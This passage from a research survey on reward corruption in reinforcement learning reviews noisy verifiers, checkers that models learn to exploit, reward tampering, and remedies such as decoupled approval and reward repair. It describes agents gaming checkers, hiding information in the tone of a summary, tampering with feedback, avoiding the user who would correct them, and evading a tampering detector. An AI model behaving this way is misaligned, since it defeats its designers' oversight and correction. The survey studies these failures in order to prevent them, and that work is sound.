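Everything on the right except $Y$ is positive, so the sign of $Y$ determines whether wrong answers become more or less common. If $Y$ is positive, wrong answers die out. If it is zero, there is no systematic change, and if it is negative, wrong answers take over. A model that never gives a correct answer learns nothing in any of these cases, because there are no correct answers to reinforce. If there are several kinds of correct and wrong answers, the speed changes but the direction doesn't, as long as the error rates are the same for every kind. With a penalty for leaving the reference policy, training settles between that policy and the outcome without the penalty,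 so wrong answers end up rarer than under the reference policy if $Y$ is positive.

Rad and colleagues estimate that an index of 0.5 roughly doubles the steps needed. That is about right early on, but their equation implies longer delays later. Suppose the checker rejects a quarter of correct answers and accepts a quarter of wrong ones, which gives an index of 0.5. Cutting wrong answers from 50 to 10 percent then takes about 2.4 times as long as with a perfect checker, and cutting them from 50 to 1 percent takes about five times as long. With a perfect checker, $\sigma$ shrinks as wrong answers become rare, which magnifies the remaining signal. False negatives stop $\sigma$ from shrinking, so the delay grows.

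To test the model, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on 10,239 Python programming problems. They ran unit tests on each program and then randomly flipped the verdicts at rates they chose. Each run lasted 1,410 steps without a penalty, and they repeated each setting five times. Before training, the model solved 12.8 percent of 594 separate validation problems at the first attempt.

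| False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Youden's index | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 20.8% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 13.4% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The direction of change matches the theory, and the drop between an index of 0 and one of −0.1 is striking. The experiment is much weaker evidence that noisy and clean training eventually lead to the same result. The noisy runs were still behind the clean ones when training stopped, and Rad and colleagues say they are agnostic about the eventual outcome.

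The two rows with an index of 0.3 also differ, because false positives did more harm than false negatives. The early stage of training explains this better than the last stage, which Rad and colleagues connect it to. When only 12.8 percent of answers are correct, a checker that accepts 70 percent of the wrong ones produces a much larger $\sigma$ than one that accepts none of them, so learning is about 2.3 times slower according to the equation. For the last stage, their theory favours the checker that makes no false negatives, which did worse.

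Other experiments partly support this. Gupta and Joshi report that Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for 40 percent of the questions in a mathematics task. Qwen2.5-7B's score on a standard test still rose from 4.8 to 72.0 percent, compared with 75.9 percent without flips. With half the questions flipped, it learned nothing, as expected when the index is zero. Wrong answers earn the reward on a flipped question, so a policy optimized for each question separately would get 40 percent of them wrong. The model presumably learned anyway because nothing about a question revealed whether its rewards were flipped.

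But in the same study, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30 percent of questions flipped, although the index was 0.4. El Mansouri and colleagues, also in the review, found that independent flips lowered performance by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending heavily on the model. They trained for a fixed time with a penalty and left out a standard limit on the size of each update. Restoring that limit in a short test recovered about 6 points, so their set-up probably explains part of the loss. The index doesn't explain every gain either, since some models improve even on rewards that carry no information.

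### Two ways a positive index can mislead

In a longer task, the identity for the average reward still holds at every step, but it no longer guarantees that the optimal policy for the corrupted reward is also optimal for the true reward. For example, suppose an agent can finish a task at any step or keep working. Finishing gives a true reward of 1 and ends the episode, and every other step gives a true reward of 0. The checker again has a false-positive rate of 0.2 and a false-negative rate of 0.1, and the discount factor is 0.9.

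| Policy | True return | Expected observed return |
|---|---|---|
| Finish at once | 1 | 0.9 |
| Stay active forever | 0 | $0.2+0.18+0.162+\dots=2$ |

The index is 0.7, yet the best policy for the observed reward is never to finish. The false-positive rate $\rho_+$ adds 0.2 to the expected reward of every step, so an agent collects more of these additions by staying active. Finishing would be better than waiting forever only if $\rho_+$ were below 0.09, or below 0.009 with a discount factor of 0.99. If every episode lasted the same number of steps, the additions would be equal for all policies, and any positive index would preserve the optimal policy.

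The other problem can arise even when the agent gives a single answer. Suppose a prompt has one correct answer, which the checker accepts 90 percent of the time, and 100 wrong ones. The checker accepts 99 of the wrong answers 9 percent of the time and the last one always. If the model gives all the wrong answers equally often, the false-positive rate is

$$\frac{99\times0.09+1}{100}\approx0.10,$$

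so the index is about 0.8, which looks excellent. But the answer with the highest expected reward is the wrong one that always passes, and an agent that finds it has the largest possible regret.

The index was an average over the wrong answers the model gave at the start of training. As training makes the wrong answer that always passes more common, the false-positive rate rises. The index falls to zero when that answer makes up 89 percent of the wrong answers, and it ends at −0.1.

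The problem would not show up under weak optimisation. Suppose the model starts by answering correctly half the time, and training penalises departure from that starting policy. The optimal policy under this penalty is correct 69 percent of the time when the penalty weight is $\tau=1$ and 97 percent when $\tau=0.1$. As the penalty weakens further, accuracy falls to 40 percent at $\tau=0.02$ and less than 1 percent at $\tau=0.01$.

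An optimal policy for the observed reward gives only the answers that the checker accepts most often. When the agent gives one answer to each prompt, every such policy is also optimal for the true reward exactly when, for every prompt, the checker accepts some correct answer more often than every wrong one. If a wrong answer ties with the most often accepted correct answer on some prompt, and no wrong answer does better on any prompt, only some of these policies are optimal for the true reward.

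When the error rates are fixed, this condition is the same as a positive index. When they vary, the best policy for the observed reward can also be best for the true reward even if the index is negative. Suppose a correct answer can be written in 100 equally common ways, and the checker always accepts one of them and rejects the other 99. It accepts each wrong answer 5 percent of the time. The index is $0.01-0.05=-0.04$, but the best policy for the observed reward is to write the correct answer in the accepted form.

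### Training with systematic errors

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, call a checker's error random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is correct, not on the prompt or anything else in the answer. Otherwise the error is systematic, and a model may learn to trigger or avoid it. They trained two small models, OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-1.7B, to add and subtract decimal numbers, and built particular faults into the checker.

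Random errors mostly delayed learning, as Rad and colleagues predict. So did systematic false negatives, even extreme ones. When the checker rejected every correct answer written in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese. OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words, which caused the language-identification program to misclassify its answers. Only correct policies were optimal for the observed reward, as is the case with any strict checker that still accepts some correct answers.

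Systematic false positives caused lasting losses in accuracy. One checker accepted any answer containing "Certainly". The model learned to begin with that word and usually did the arithmetic properly, but its accuracy stopped at 64.3 percent, compared with 85.6 percent under a perfect checker. Another checker accepted any answer containing "python". The model learned to write code followed by invented output, and its accuracy fell to 0.6 percent.

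Both checkers accepted every correct answer and some wrong ones, so some, but not all, of the policies that were optimal for the corrupted reward were also optimal for the true reward. Egashira and colleagues found that the outcome depended mostly on how often the model used the trigger at the start and whether answers with the trigger were better or worse than the rest. Common triggers led to collapse if they went with worse answers and to a plateau if they went with better ones. Rare triggers that went with worse answers tended to disappear.

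The "python" result does not fit Rad and colleagues' law. A checker that never rejects a correct answer cannot have a negative index, so the law predicts that accuracy should never fall. But the law assumes that the checker has the same error rate on all wrong answers, and that the model can adjust the probability of each kind of answer separately. In the "python" case, the model learned a whole way of answering, and most answers of that kind were wrong.

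A checker with fewer errors can do more harm. Egashira and colleagues also tested a checker that accepted any number within a certain distance of the correct total, then made it stricter by accepting errors on only one side of the total. The stricter checker accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but training ended with lower accuracy, probably because the model learned to give answers that were too high or too low. They conclude that neither the overall error rate nor Youden's index can predict the outcome when errors are systematic.

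Similar failures occur with checkers that nobody has sabotaged. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment by Zhao and colleagues in which a language model judged the answers and tended to accept openings that sounded like reasoning. After training, 94 percent of the outputs were simply "Thought Process:".

But a systematic error does not always spread to other tasks. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied MBPP, a collection of programming tasks with about three tests each. A wrong program that passes these tests passes them every time, so the error never averages out. Zhang trained models on 250 of the tasks, rewarding some models with the original tests and others with about 100 extra tests per task, and then used the extra tests to score all the models on other tasks.

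In the main experiment, the original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but the models trained on them ended only 0.20 points behind on the other tasks, with a statistical upper limit of 0.75 points on the gap. About half of the rewarded programs that failed the extra tests were wrong, and most of the other failures were due to problems with the tests. The share of rewarded programs that were wrong did not grow during training, and untrained models already made the same mistakes. Containment fails where a wrong program always passes, but 400 training steps did not lead these models, which had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, towards such programs. Larger models or longer training might still produce them.

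### Correcting the reward when the errors are random

Someone who knows the error rates can undo their effect on the average. In 2018, Wang, Liu and Li, in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, adapted a method from supervised learning that replaces each observed reward with

$$\frac{R_{\text{observed}}-\rho_+}{Y}.$$

The average of this corrected reward equals the true reward. In the example where the agent could stay active forever, a pass becomes $0.8/0.7\approx1.14$ and a fail becomes $-0.2/0.7\approx-0.29$. Staying active then averages 0 per step and finishing averages 1, so finishing is optimal again. For rewards with more than two levels, the method inverts a confusion matrix, a table of the probabilities that each true reward produces each observed one.

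Wang and colleagues prove that Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action, reaches the optimal values with these corrected rewards. However, the correction increases variance. Their upper bound on the number of samples grows with $1/Y^2$, so an index $Y$ of 0.1 may require 100 times as many samples as a perfect checker. The correction is undefined at an index of zero because it divides by the index. It can work in principle with a negative index, because dividing by a negative number reverses the inverted ranking, but only if the designer knows that the index is negative.

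Wang and colleagues' method avoids the No Free Lunch theorem of Everitt and colleagues by using known error rates. A checker that flips 30 percent of its verdicts produces the same readings as one that flips 70 percent in a world where right and wrong are swapped. Knowing the error rates rules out one of the two worlds. Wang and colleagues also estimate the rates from the readings alone, by treating the most common reading for each state and action as the true reward, which works if the majority of those readings are correct.

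Their 2018 tests included CartPole, a game where the agent balances a pole for up to 200 steps and earns 1 for each step. They sometimes changed that reward to −1. If this happens more than half the time, the average reward is negative and the agent does best to drop the pole immediately. At a noise level of 0.7, two deep-learning algorithms averaged only 17 and 12 steps with the noisy rewards, but 186 and 195 with corrected ones.

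The correction cannot fix the example with 100 wrong answers, because there it only subtracts a constant and divides by a positive number, which doesn't change the order of the answers. Gupta and Joshi report a similar limit in language models. A related correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2 when a checker rejected certain formats, but failed, even with the true error rates, when the reference answers were wrong in ways that matched the model's own mistakes.

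Chen, Zhu and Perrault's distributional reward critic uses the most frequent observed reward instead of the average. The critic is a neural network that splits the range of rewards into intervals and predicts, for each state and action, how likely the observed reward is to fall in each interval. The agent then learns from the most likely interval. They prove that, as the number of samples grows, a sufficiently flexible network recovers the true rewards exactly if the true reward is the most frequent observation for every state and action and the designers know the intervals.

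This fixes the grader that misread 0.6 as 0 a third of the time, since 0.6 is still its most frequent reading. It also works in the example of staying active, where the most frequent reading is 0 for waiting and 1 for finishing. It only partly works in the example with 100 wrong answers, because the critic would give a reward of 1 both to the correct answer and to the wrong one that always passes, so the two would tie.

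A revised version also works out the intervals during training. Chen, Zhu and Perrault (2025), in *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards*, tested it on simulated robots whose rewards moved to a random interval with some probability. Its true return was the best, or within 5 percent of the best, in 44 of 48 settings, although every method did worse as the noise increased.

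The assumption about the most frequent reading can fail in cases where a positive index is enough. In one of Rad and colleagues' experiments, the checker rejected 70 percent of correct programs and accepted no wrong ones. The average reward was still higher for correct programs, and the model improved by 3.2 points. But the most frequent reading for every program was a fail, so a critic that relied on it would have given no reward to any program.

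## Whether the agent can find and correct the corruption

Relying on the most frequent reading fails if a short circuit produces the maximum reading on every visit to a state. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent has no other reading to compare it with, because it can observe a state's reward only while in that state. Everitt and colleagues call such states self-observing.

Greater capability doesn't remove this problem. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) converted Leike and colleagues' 2017 gridworlds into text and gave them to language models without saying what the designers wanted. In the tomato garden, where a bucket makes dry plants look watered, GPT-5-mini averaged 13.3 on the visible reward and 3.4 on the hidden measure of watering. When Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller models on some of the grids, the gap widened. Information from outside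 the reward did help. In a boat race, Qwen3-235B-Instruct's hidden score rose from −9 to 22, out of about 45, when they added an instruction to complete laps to the prompt.

### Letting one state report on another

Everitt and colleagues give the agent such information in a model called decoupled reinforcement learning. In each state $s$, the agent sees the name of a randomly chosen state $s'$ and a reading $\hat R_s(s')$ of that state's reward. The reading is blank if the agent can't observe the reward of $s'$ from $s$. Ordinary reinforcement learning is the special case in which the agent can observe only the reward of the state it is in. In the decoupled case, the household robot could stand in the kitchen and ask someone about the reward for standing in the shower.

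In the model, errors depend on where the agent is when it takes a reading, as with a faulty sensor. A corrupt state is one where readings may be false, whichever state they describe. At most $q$ states are corrupt, and the designers may know that certain others are safe.

In the paper's example there are two states, rewards are 0 or 1, and at most one state is corrupt.

| Kind of feedback | Readings taken in state 1 | Readings taken in state 2 | True rewards that fit |
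|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupled | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 | (0, 1) |
| Ordinary | 0 and blank | blank and 1 | (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1) |

With decoupled feedback, both states give the same report, so it could be false only if both states were corrupt. With ordinary feedback, either reading could be false, and the agent can rule out only the possibility that both are false.

The agent in this example is lucky that the reports agree. If they had differed, it could not have told which state was corrupt. Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent can always learn every true reward if each state meets one of two conditions:

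- at least one safe state can observe it, or
- more than $2q$ states can observe it.

A reading from a safe state is correct by assumption. At most $q$ observers are wrong, so if there are more than $2q$ observers, more than $q$ are right. Their readings all match, so the true value wins a majority vote. Exactly $2q$ observers would not be enough, because $q$ corrupt ones could all give the same false value and tie the vote.

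In the earlier example with five risky states, no agent could detect that the rewards of states 1 and 5 were swapped. Now suppose that the agent can observe all five rewards from every state. It still sees the swapped values from states 1 and 5, but it sees the true ones from states 2, 3 and 4. The agent accepts the values seen from the majority of states, three against two, and goes to state 1, where the true reward is 1.

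The Bayesian agent failed in the earlier setting, but here its regret per step also falls to zero. An agent that explores until it knows the rewards and then runs a standard learning algorithm achieves this in every possible world. The Bayesian agent has the lowest expected regret under its own beliefs, so its regret per step must also fall to zero in every world to which it gives a positive probability.

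The theorem gives little information about how long the agent needs. In the proof, the agent acts at random until it has taken every reading from every state, and the bound on the expected time grows exponentially with the length of the longest trip. With four actions and a longest trip of ten steps, one factor in the bound is $4^{20}$, about a trillion. An agent that explores more systematically should need far less time.

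### Human actions, stories and careful evaluation

Everitt and colleagues apply the theorem to three other ways of teaching an agent what people value.

An agent can watch a person act and infer what that person prefers. But an action mostly reveals the relative value of states that the person could soon reach, so the agent may be able to learn about each state from only a few states. In one example, the agent's sensors in state 2 always show the person choosing the action that favours state 2, yet the person ends up in each of two states half the time. The person may like state 2 but be unable to stay there reliably, or may be trying to leave and succeeding half the time while the sensors misreport the action. The person's actions in state 1 have no effect, so watching them there doesn't help the agent tell which explanation is right. An agent that considers sensor faults unlikely stays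 in state 2 and may have the largest possible regret. This example is more contrived than the shower example, and Everitt and colleagues think that agents that learn by watching people may be less vulnerable than ordinary agents.

Stories do better, because an agent can hear them in many places and they can describe almost any situation. A single place where the agent hears only flattering stories about itself would be outvoted. A supervisor's occasional careful evaluations can meet the other condition, if the agent returns to a secure laboratory to hear what each situation is worth.

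These conclusions cover faulty sensors but not faulty teachers. If most stories praise the same bad outcome, every observer gives the same false report, and the vote returns it. Everitt and colleagues accept that biased stories and irrational supervisors need different assumptions. They also note that no agent can distinguish a world without corruption from one where every state is consistently corrupt. They recommend combining several kinds of evidence, as children do when they learn from pain, example, stories and their parents' judgements. This helps to the extent that the kinds of evidence have different faults.

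### Corruption that stands out from its surroundings

An agent with only ordinary readings can still find corrupt states if it has the distance measure $d$ from *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes*, which limits how much the true rewards of two states can differ. Two states conflict if their observed rewards differ by more than this limit, and each state gets a score based on the number or size of its conflicts.

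The paper's assumption that corruption is more severe than any clean variation means, precisely, that every corrupt state scores higher, counting only its conflicts with clean states, than any clean state does counting all of its conflicts. The detection algorithm then works as follows:

1. Sort the states from the highest score to the lowest.
2. Take the next state and check whether it conflicts with any state not yet marked as corrupt.
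3. If it does, mark it as corrupt and return to step 2. If it does not, stop.

Under the assumption, all the corrupt states come first in the list. Each of them conflicts with at least one clean state, so the algorithm marks it. Clean states never conflict with each other, so the algorithm stops at the first clean state.

The 2019 paper tested this on a grid of 25 squares. The goal, in one corner, was worth 10, and the reward fell with distance to 6 along the far edges. Two of the other corners had a true reward of 6 but an observed reward of 11. With distance measured in steps along the grid, each corrupted corner conflicts with eight clean squares, while no clean square has more than two conflicts.

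Finding the corrupt states doesn't reveal their true rewards, but it does limit them. The agent replaces the reward in each state $x$ with the lowest value that the clean states allow:

$$\underline R(x)=\max_{y\ \text{clean}}\big(\dot R(y)-d(x,y)\big).$$

In a clean state, the pessimistic estimate equals the true reward. In a corner of the grid with a false reward, the neighbour worth 7 is one step away, so the true reward is at least 6, and no other square raises that bound. The pessimistic estimate is therefore 6, which happens to be the corner's true reward.

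The corrected reward is never higher than the true one, so the earlier result about corruption that only lowers rewards applies. That result implies the paper's proposition that the correction restores containment if some truly optimal policy avoids every corrupt state.

In the 2019 experiment, an agent trained on the uncorrected reward went straight to a false corner. Its observed reward was 73 per episode, but its true reward was 48. An agent trained on the corrected reward earned a true reward of 64, as much as an agent trained on the true reward, but learned more slowly.

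| Grid | Agent | True reward | Episodes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| False corners only | Uncorrected | 48 | 5,421 |
| False corners only | Corrected | 64 | 57,000 |
| False corners only | Trained on true reward | 64 | 31,410 |
| Further false squares on the best route | Uncorrected | 48 | 4,194 |
| Further false squares on the best route | Corrected | 64 | 94,380 |
| Further false squares on the best route | Trained on true reward | 64 | 45,310 |

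On the second grid, the best route crosses a corrupt square, so the proposition does not apply. The method still worked because that route remained the best after the correction.

The designer has to supply the distance between states, which was easy in these grids. If the true reward drops suddenly, as at the edge of a cliff, the designer must set a large distance between the states on either side, and a false difference in reward of the same size between them would then go unnoticed. Corruption can also be gradual. If the robot's sensor read a little higher with each step towards the shower, neighbouring readings might never conflict.

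### When the agent's actions change the feedback

So far, each state's corruption has been constant, and the agent has only had to find it. But an agent may also be able to change how its reward is produced. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a grid of rocks and diamonds. The designers want diamonds in the goal area, but the reward program initially favours rocks. A user standing on the grid will correct the program if the agent passes by. The agent can also step on two tiles that switch the rewards for rocks and diamonds between −1 and 1. An ordinary optimal agent sets both rewards to 1 and collects everything.

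One remedy is for the agent to judge its plans by its current reward program, so that a plan to rewrite the program earns nothing extra. This isn't enough if the agent also predicts how a later change would affect its own behaviour. Such an agent avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks, because a corrected program would make it stop. If it plans as though the current program will always guide it, it neither avoids the user nor touches the tiles. It meets the user in the course of its work and collects diamonds after the user corrects the program.

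Another remedy is for the agent to treat everything the user does as evidence about a fixed true reward. Under some conditions on the feedback, the agent's only incentive to influence that evidence is to make it more informative, though this might still include interrogating the user by force. But the agent never observes the true reward, so it can't learn from experience how the evidence relates to that reward. The designers have to specify the relation, and a model of how a rational user gives feedback does not describe feedback that the agent has altered.

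### Separating the action from the question

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, remove the incentive to tamper by changing which action the feedback is about. Their agents learn from approval, which is a supervisor's judgement of how good an action is. This judgement takes the action's later consequences into account, so the agent picks the action with the highest approval at each step.

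Approval alone does not prevent tampering. Suppose working has an approval of 1, while pressing a button has an approval of 0 but adds 10 to the next approval reading. An agent that gets feedback on the action it has just taken reads 1 for working and 10 for pressing the button, so it learns to press the button.

In decoupled approval, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It performs one and asks the supervisor about the other, and training uses only the answer. If the policy presses the button half the time, the button adds an average of 5 to the answer, whichever action the question is about. Answers about working then average 6 and answers about pressing average 5. The difference is 1, the same as it would be if the button had no effect on the answers.

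The general argument uses the policy gradient, a common training method that raises the probability of well-rated actions. Let $\delta(s,k)$ be the approval of the queried action $k$, and let $c$ be the amount that the performed action adds to the reading. The expected update is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k)+c)\,\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\big]+\mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\big].$$

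The last term splits into a product because the two actions are independent. The second factor is zero because the probabilities of all actions add up to 1. So tampering has no effect, on average, on what the agent learns.

Uesato and colleagues tested this in 2020 in a 3D game where an agent collects apples. The game stored the feedback as the distance between two blocks, so the agent could change the feedback by moving them. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the feedback was ever wrong by more than 10.

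| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Mean true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary reward with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| True reward that the agent cannot alter | 6% | 14.8 |

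The agent in the last row had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6 percent was presumably accidental. Much of the improvement came from approval itself, since an agent that ignores later rewards won't make a detour to reach the blocks. Decoupling mattered when the blocks lay along the agent's route. The detector, a neural network that penalised suspected tampering, worked well on an agent that had not trained against it, but an agent that did learned to move each block a little at a time and escaped detection in 46 percent of episodes.

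The guarantee assumes that the supervisor's approval is accurate and that tampering adds the same amount to every answer. In the experiment, the approval came from a network trained on the true rewards. Uesato and colleagues consider the second assumption too strong for many real settings, because an action might raise only its own approval, for example by persuading the supervisor that it was a good idea. Suppose the button adds 10 only to answers about pressing the button, and the agent presses it with probability $p$. Those answers then average $10p$, while answers about working average 1, so training favours the button once $p$ exceeds 0.1. An agent that rarely presses it at the start would be safe on average, which fits their suggestion that weaker assumptions may be enough while such actions are rare.

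In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tried a related idea on language models. They trained each step only on its own reward and an overseer's forecast of how useful the step would be later. In one task, a model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, which had to pass them. Ordinary training produced tests that were correct but too easy, and programs that did badly on separate, thorough tests. When they kept the same rewards but trained each step separately, the model scored lower on the observed reward and higher on the thorough tests.

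The forecast must not depend on what actually happens. In another task, a model had to remove an applicant's nationality from a loan application before a decision. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the decisions of a fixed second model, the first model learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summary. The method also does not fix faults within a single step, such as flattering a user. And because the agent learns only plans that look good to the overseer, it may miss good plans that nobody foresaw.

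### Repairing a reward with comparisons

A designer with a mostly sensible reward may need to change it in only a few places. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, add a learned correction $g$ to the designer's reward:

$$\hat R_{\text{repaired}}=\hat R_{\text{designer}}+g.$$

In each round, the method trains an agent on the current reward and compares its behaviour with that of a reference policy. A person judges which is better, and these comparisons determine the next correction to the reward. Training the correction discourages changes where the designer's reward already ranks a pair correctly. Where it ranks a pair wrongly, training favours lowering the reward of the worse behaviour and leaving the reward of the better one unchanged.

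The three-state example shows why the direction matters. The true rewards for A, B and C are 1, 0.6 and 0, the observed rewards are 1, 0.6 and 1.2, and the reference policy goes to B. The agent goes to C, and the person prefers B. Lowering C's reward below 0.6 fits this judgement and correctly makes A the best choice. Raising B's reward above 1.2 fits it equally well, but then the agent goes to B and has a regret of 4. Later rounds would compare B with B, so the agent would learn nothing more.

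Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that once the trained policy stops changing from one round to the next, it earns at least as much true return as the reference policy. The proof assumes that people make no mistakes and judge each course of behaviour by its regret, meaning how much its choices lost compared with the best available. It also assumes that they compare every possible pair of behaviours and that the repaired reward fits all their judgements. An optimal policy for the repaired reward has no regret under that reward, so people cannot have judged the reference policy better. Since their judgements are correct, the optimal policy's true regret is no larger than the reference policy's. This guarantee is much weaker than containment, as the agent that settles on B shows.

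The experiments tested the method on the traffic, pandemic, glucose and tomato settings that Laidlaw and colleagues had used. In all four, it ended up beating the reference policy and matching or beating every alternative, including learning a reward from comparisons alone and penalizing departures from the reference policy. It still matched or beat the alternatives when the reference policy was random. The comparisons were simulated from the true reward, with some random mistakes, so the experiments don't show how well the method works when people make systematic errors. In the glucose setting, training for longer on the repaired reward eventually made the results worse.

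### What each method has to trust

Because of the No Free Lunch theorem, all of these methods must rely on an uncorrupted source of information. Designers often can't train on that source directly because it is too slow or covers too little. The methods differ in which source they rely on and how much they need from it.

| Method | What it trusts | How much it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Decoupled feedback | A safe observer or an honest majority | Readings that cover every state |
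| Detecting spikes | The designer's measure of distance | A distance between any two states, but no true rewards |
| Treating feedback as evidence | The designer's model of how people give feedback | A model that also covers altered feedback |
| Decoupled approval | The supervisor's foresight, and tampering that affects all answers equally | A judgement for every training step |
| Reward repair | People's comparisons of whole courses of behaviour | New comparisons in each round |

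A majority vote doesn't require the designers to trust any particular observer, and a comparison is easier to give than a number. Foresight is more demanding, since the supervisor has to judge actions whose results nobody has seen.

Even a reliable judge can mislead training if the agent influences what the judge evaluates. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) built a language model to include the word "AI" more often in its better answers to certain prompts. A second model then compared its answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. Between answers with similar content, this judge chose the one without the word 79.4 percent of the time. But in 41 percent of the pairs used for training, the preferred answer contained the word and the rejected one did not, while the reverse happened in 0.12 percent. Human labels showed a similar imbalance. The learned reward therefore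 favoured the word, and the share of answers containing it rose from 19 to 100 percent.

The effect disappeared when Hahm and colleagues removed the link between the word and quality. More comparisons of the same kind would only have repeated the imbalance. Pairs that differed only in the word would probably have corrected it, but someone would first have had to suspect the word. Reward repair compares the model's answers with those of an independent reference policy, which at least gives the judge some material the model did not produce.

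## How much harm a small mismatch can do

The methods in the previous section can remove much of the corruption in a reward, but seldom all of it, and researchers disagree about how much the remainder matters. Some think a nearly correct reward produces nearly correct behaviour, and the bound for errors that are small everywhere supports this. Others think human values are fragile, the word Eliezer Yudkowsky used in 2009 for the idea that a world optimised for a slightly altered version of our values would contain little that we value. Several theorems support the second view. The two sets of results are compatible because they measure the size of a mismatch differently.

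### Leaving something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study an observed reward that omits some of what people value. They describe the world by a list of attributes, such as health or beauty, each measured by a number. The true reward depends on all the attributes and the observed reward on only some of them. Their main assumptions are:

- Both rewards are continuous, and each rises whenever an attribute that it counts rises.
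- Resources are limited. Every attribute adds to a total cost, and the cost can't exceed a fixed limit.
- Each attribute has a lowest possible value.
- The agent can make any trade between attributes that the limits allow, and it continues until the observed reward is as high as possible.

"Consequences of Misaligned AI" proves that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute that the observed reward omits is at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, lowering it slightly would leave the observed reward unchanged and free resources. The agent could use those resources to raise an attribute that the observed reward does count, so the original state did not maximize the observed reward.

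The argument depends on that trade, because the agent would have no reason to lower an omitted attribute if doing so freed nothing it could use elsewhere.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the theorem with a system that recommends content. The true reward is the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Their squares can add up to at most 100. The designers reward only revenue and engagement, because the other two are harder to measure. Suppose no attribute can fall below 0, and the system starts with 1 each for revenue and engagement and 7 each for diversity and well-being, a total of 16. The best possible total is 20, with 5 for each attribute. Fully optimising the observed reward gives about 7.1 each for revenue and engagement and 0 for the others, a total of about 14.1. In the paper's own simulation,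 the true reward rose at first, then fell and ended below its starting value, whichever two attributes the designers rewarded.

### When the lowest value is harmful

Driving an attribute to its minimum may do no harm. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026) gives an example with two attributes, $x$ and $y$, whose sum is at most 5. The true reward is $x+2y$ and the observed reward is $y$. Fully optimising the observed reward gives $x=0$ and $y=5$, which is also the true optimum, so containment holds even though the observed reward ignores $x$.

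Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore add a condition. Roughly, a large enough change to the world in any direction must either exceed the cost limit or push the true reward below any chosen level. (Formally, for every $u$, the states within the cost limit that have a true reward of at least $u$ must form a closed and bounded set.) Under this condition, full optimisation brings the true reward below any chosen level if an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

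Neth has two objections. First, the theorem describes what would happen if an omitted attribute could fall low enough, but it may not be able to fall that far. Second, the condition excludes every true reward that has a lower limit, including the rewards between 0 and 1 in Everitt and colleagues' model, although optimisation can clearly do harm even when there is a limit to how bad things can get.

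Another of Neth's examples shows how much the floor and the starting point matter. Both attributes, $x$ and $y$, are at least 0, the cost limit is $2^x+2^y\le20$, the true reward is $x+y$, and the observed reward is $x$ alone. The true reward is highest, at about 6.64, when each attribute is about 3.32. Fully optimising the observed reward gives $x\approx4.25$ and $y=0$. This lowers the true reward from 6 to about 4.25 if the world starts with 3 of each attribute, but raises it from 4 to about 4.25 if the world starts with 2 of each, because the floor stops the agent from lowering $y$ any further.

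Neth proposes two other conditions, which also work when the true reward has a lower limit:

- Minimal Balance: in every truly optimal state, at least one omitted attribute is above its minimum. By the first theorem, no state can then be optimal for both rewards, so even overlap fails.
- Actual Balance: some omitted attribute is above its minimum now, and every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present one. Full optimisation then leaves the world worse than it started.

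The example meets the first condition wherever it starts. It meets the second if it starts with 3 of each attribute, but not if it starts with 2. Neither condition predicts how soon the true reward will fall.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also suggest remedies. If the agent can hold the omitted attributes constant, and the observed reward is correct while they stay constant, then any gain in observed reward is an equal gain in true reward. If the designers also keep changing which attributes they reward, always choosing the ones that currently matter most and least relative to the resources they use, the process converges on the true optimum. Neth replies that designers usually omit attributes because they can't measure them, and that these remedies require measuring or controlling those attributes.

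### Counting everything but weighing it wrongly

Neth's other criticism is that the model covers only observed rewards that leave attributes out. Designers could instead count every attribute but give some of them the wrong weight, or reward something that people don't value because it usually accompanies something they do. (The first theorem partly covers the second case, because its proof never uses the true reward.)

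Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, study rewards that count everything. They first define an optimiser in general terms. It starts from a probability distribution over states of the world, a target reward $g$ and a number $k$ that measures its power, and it produces a new distribution. It must meet these requirements:

- When $k$ is 0, the distribution stays the same.
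- The expected target reward never falls as $k$ grows.
- As $k$ grows without limit, almost all the probability moves to states whose target reward is close to the highest possible, and the expected target reward approaches that maximum.

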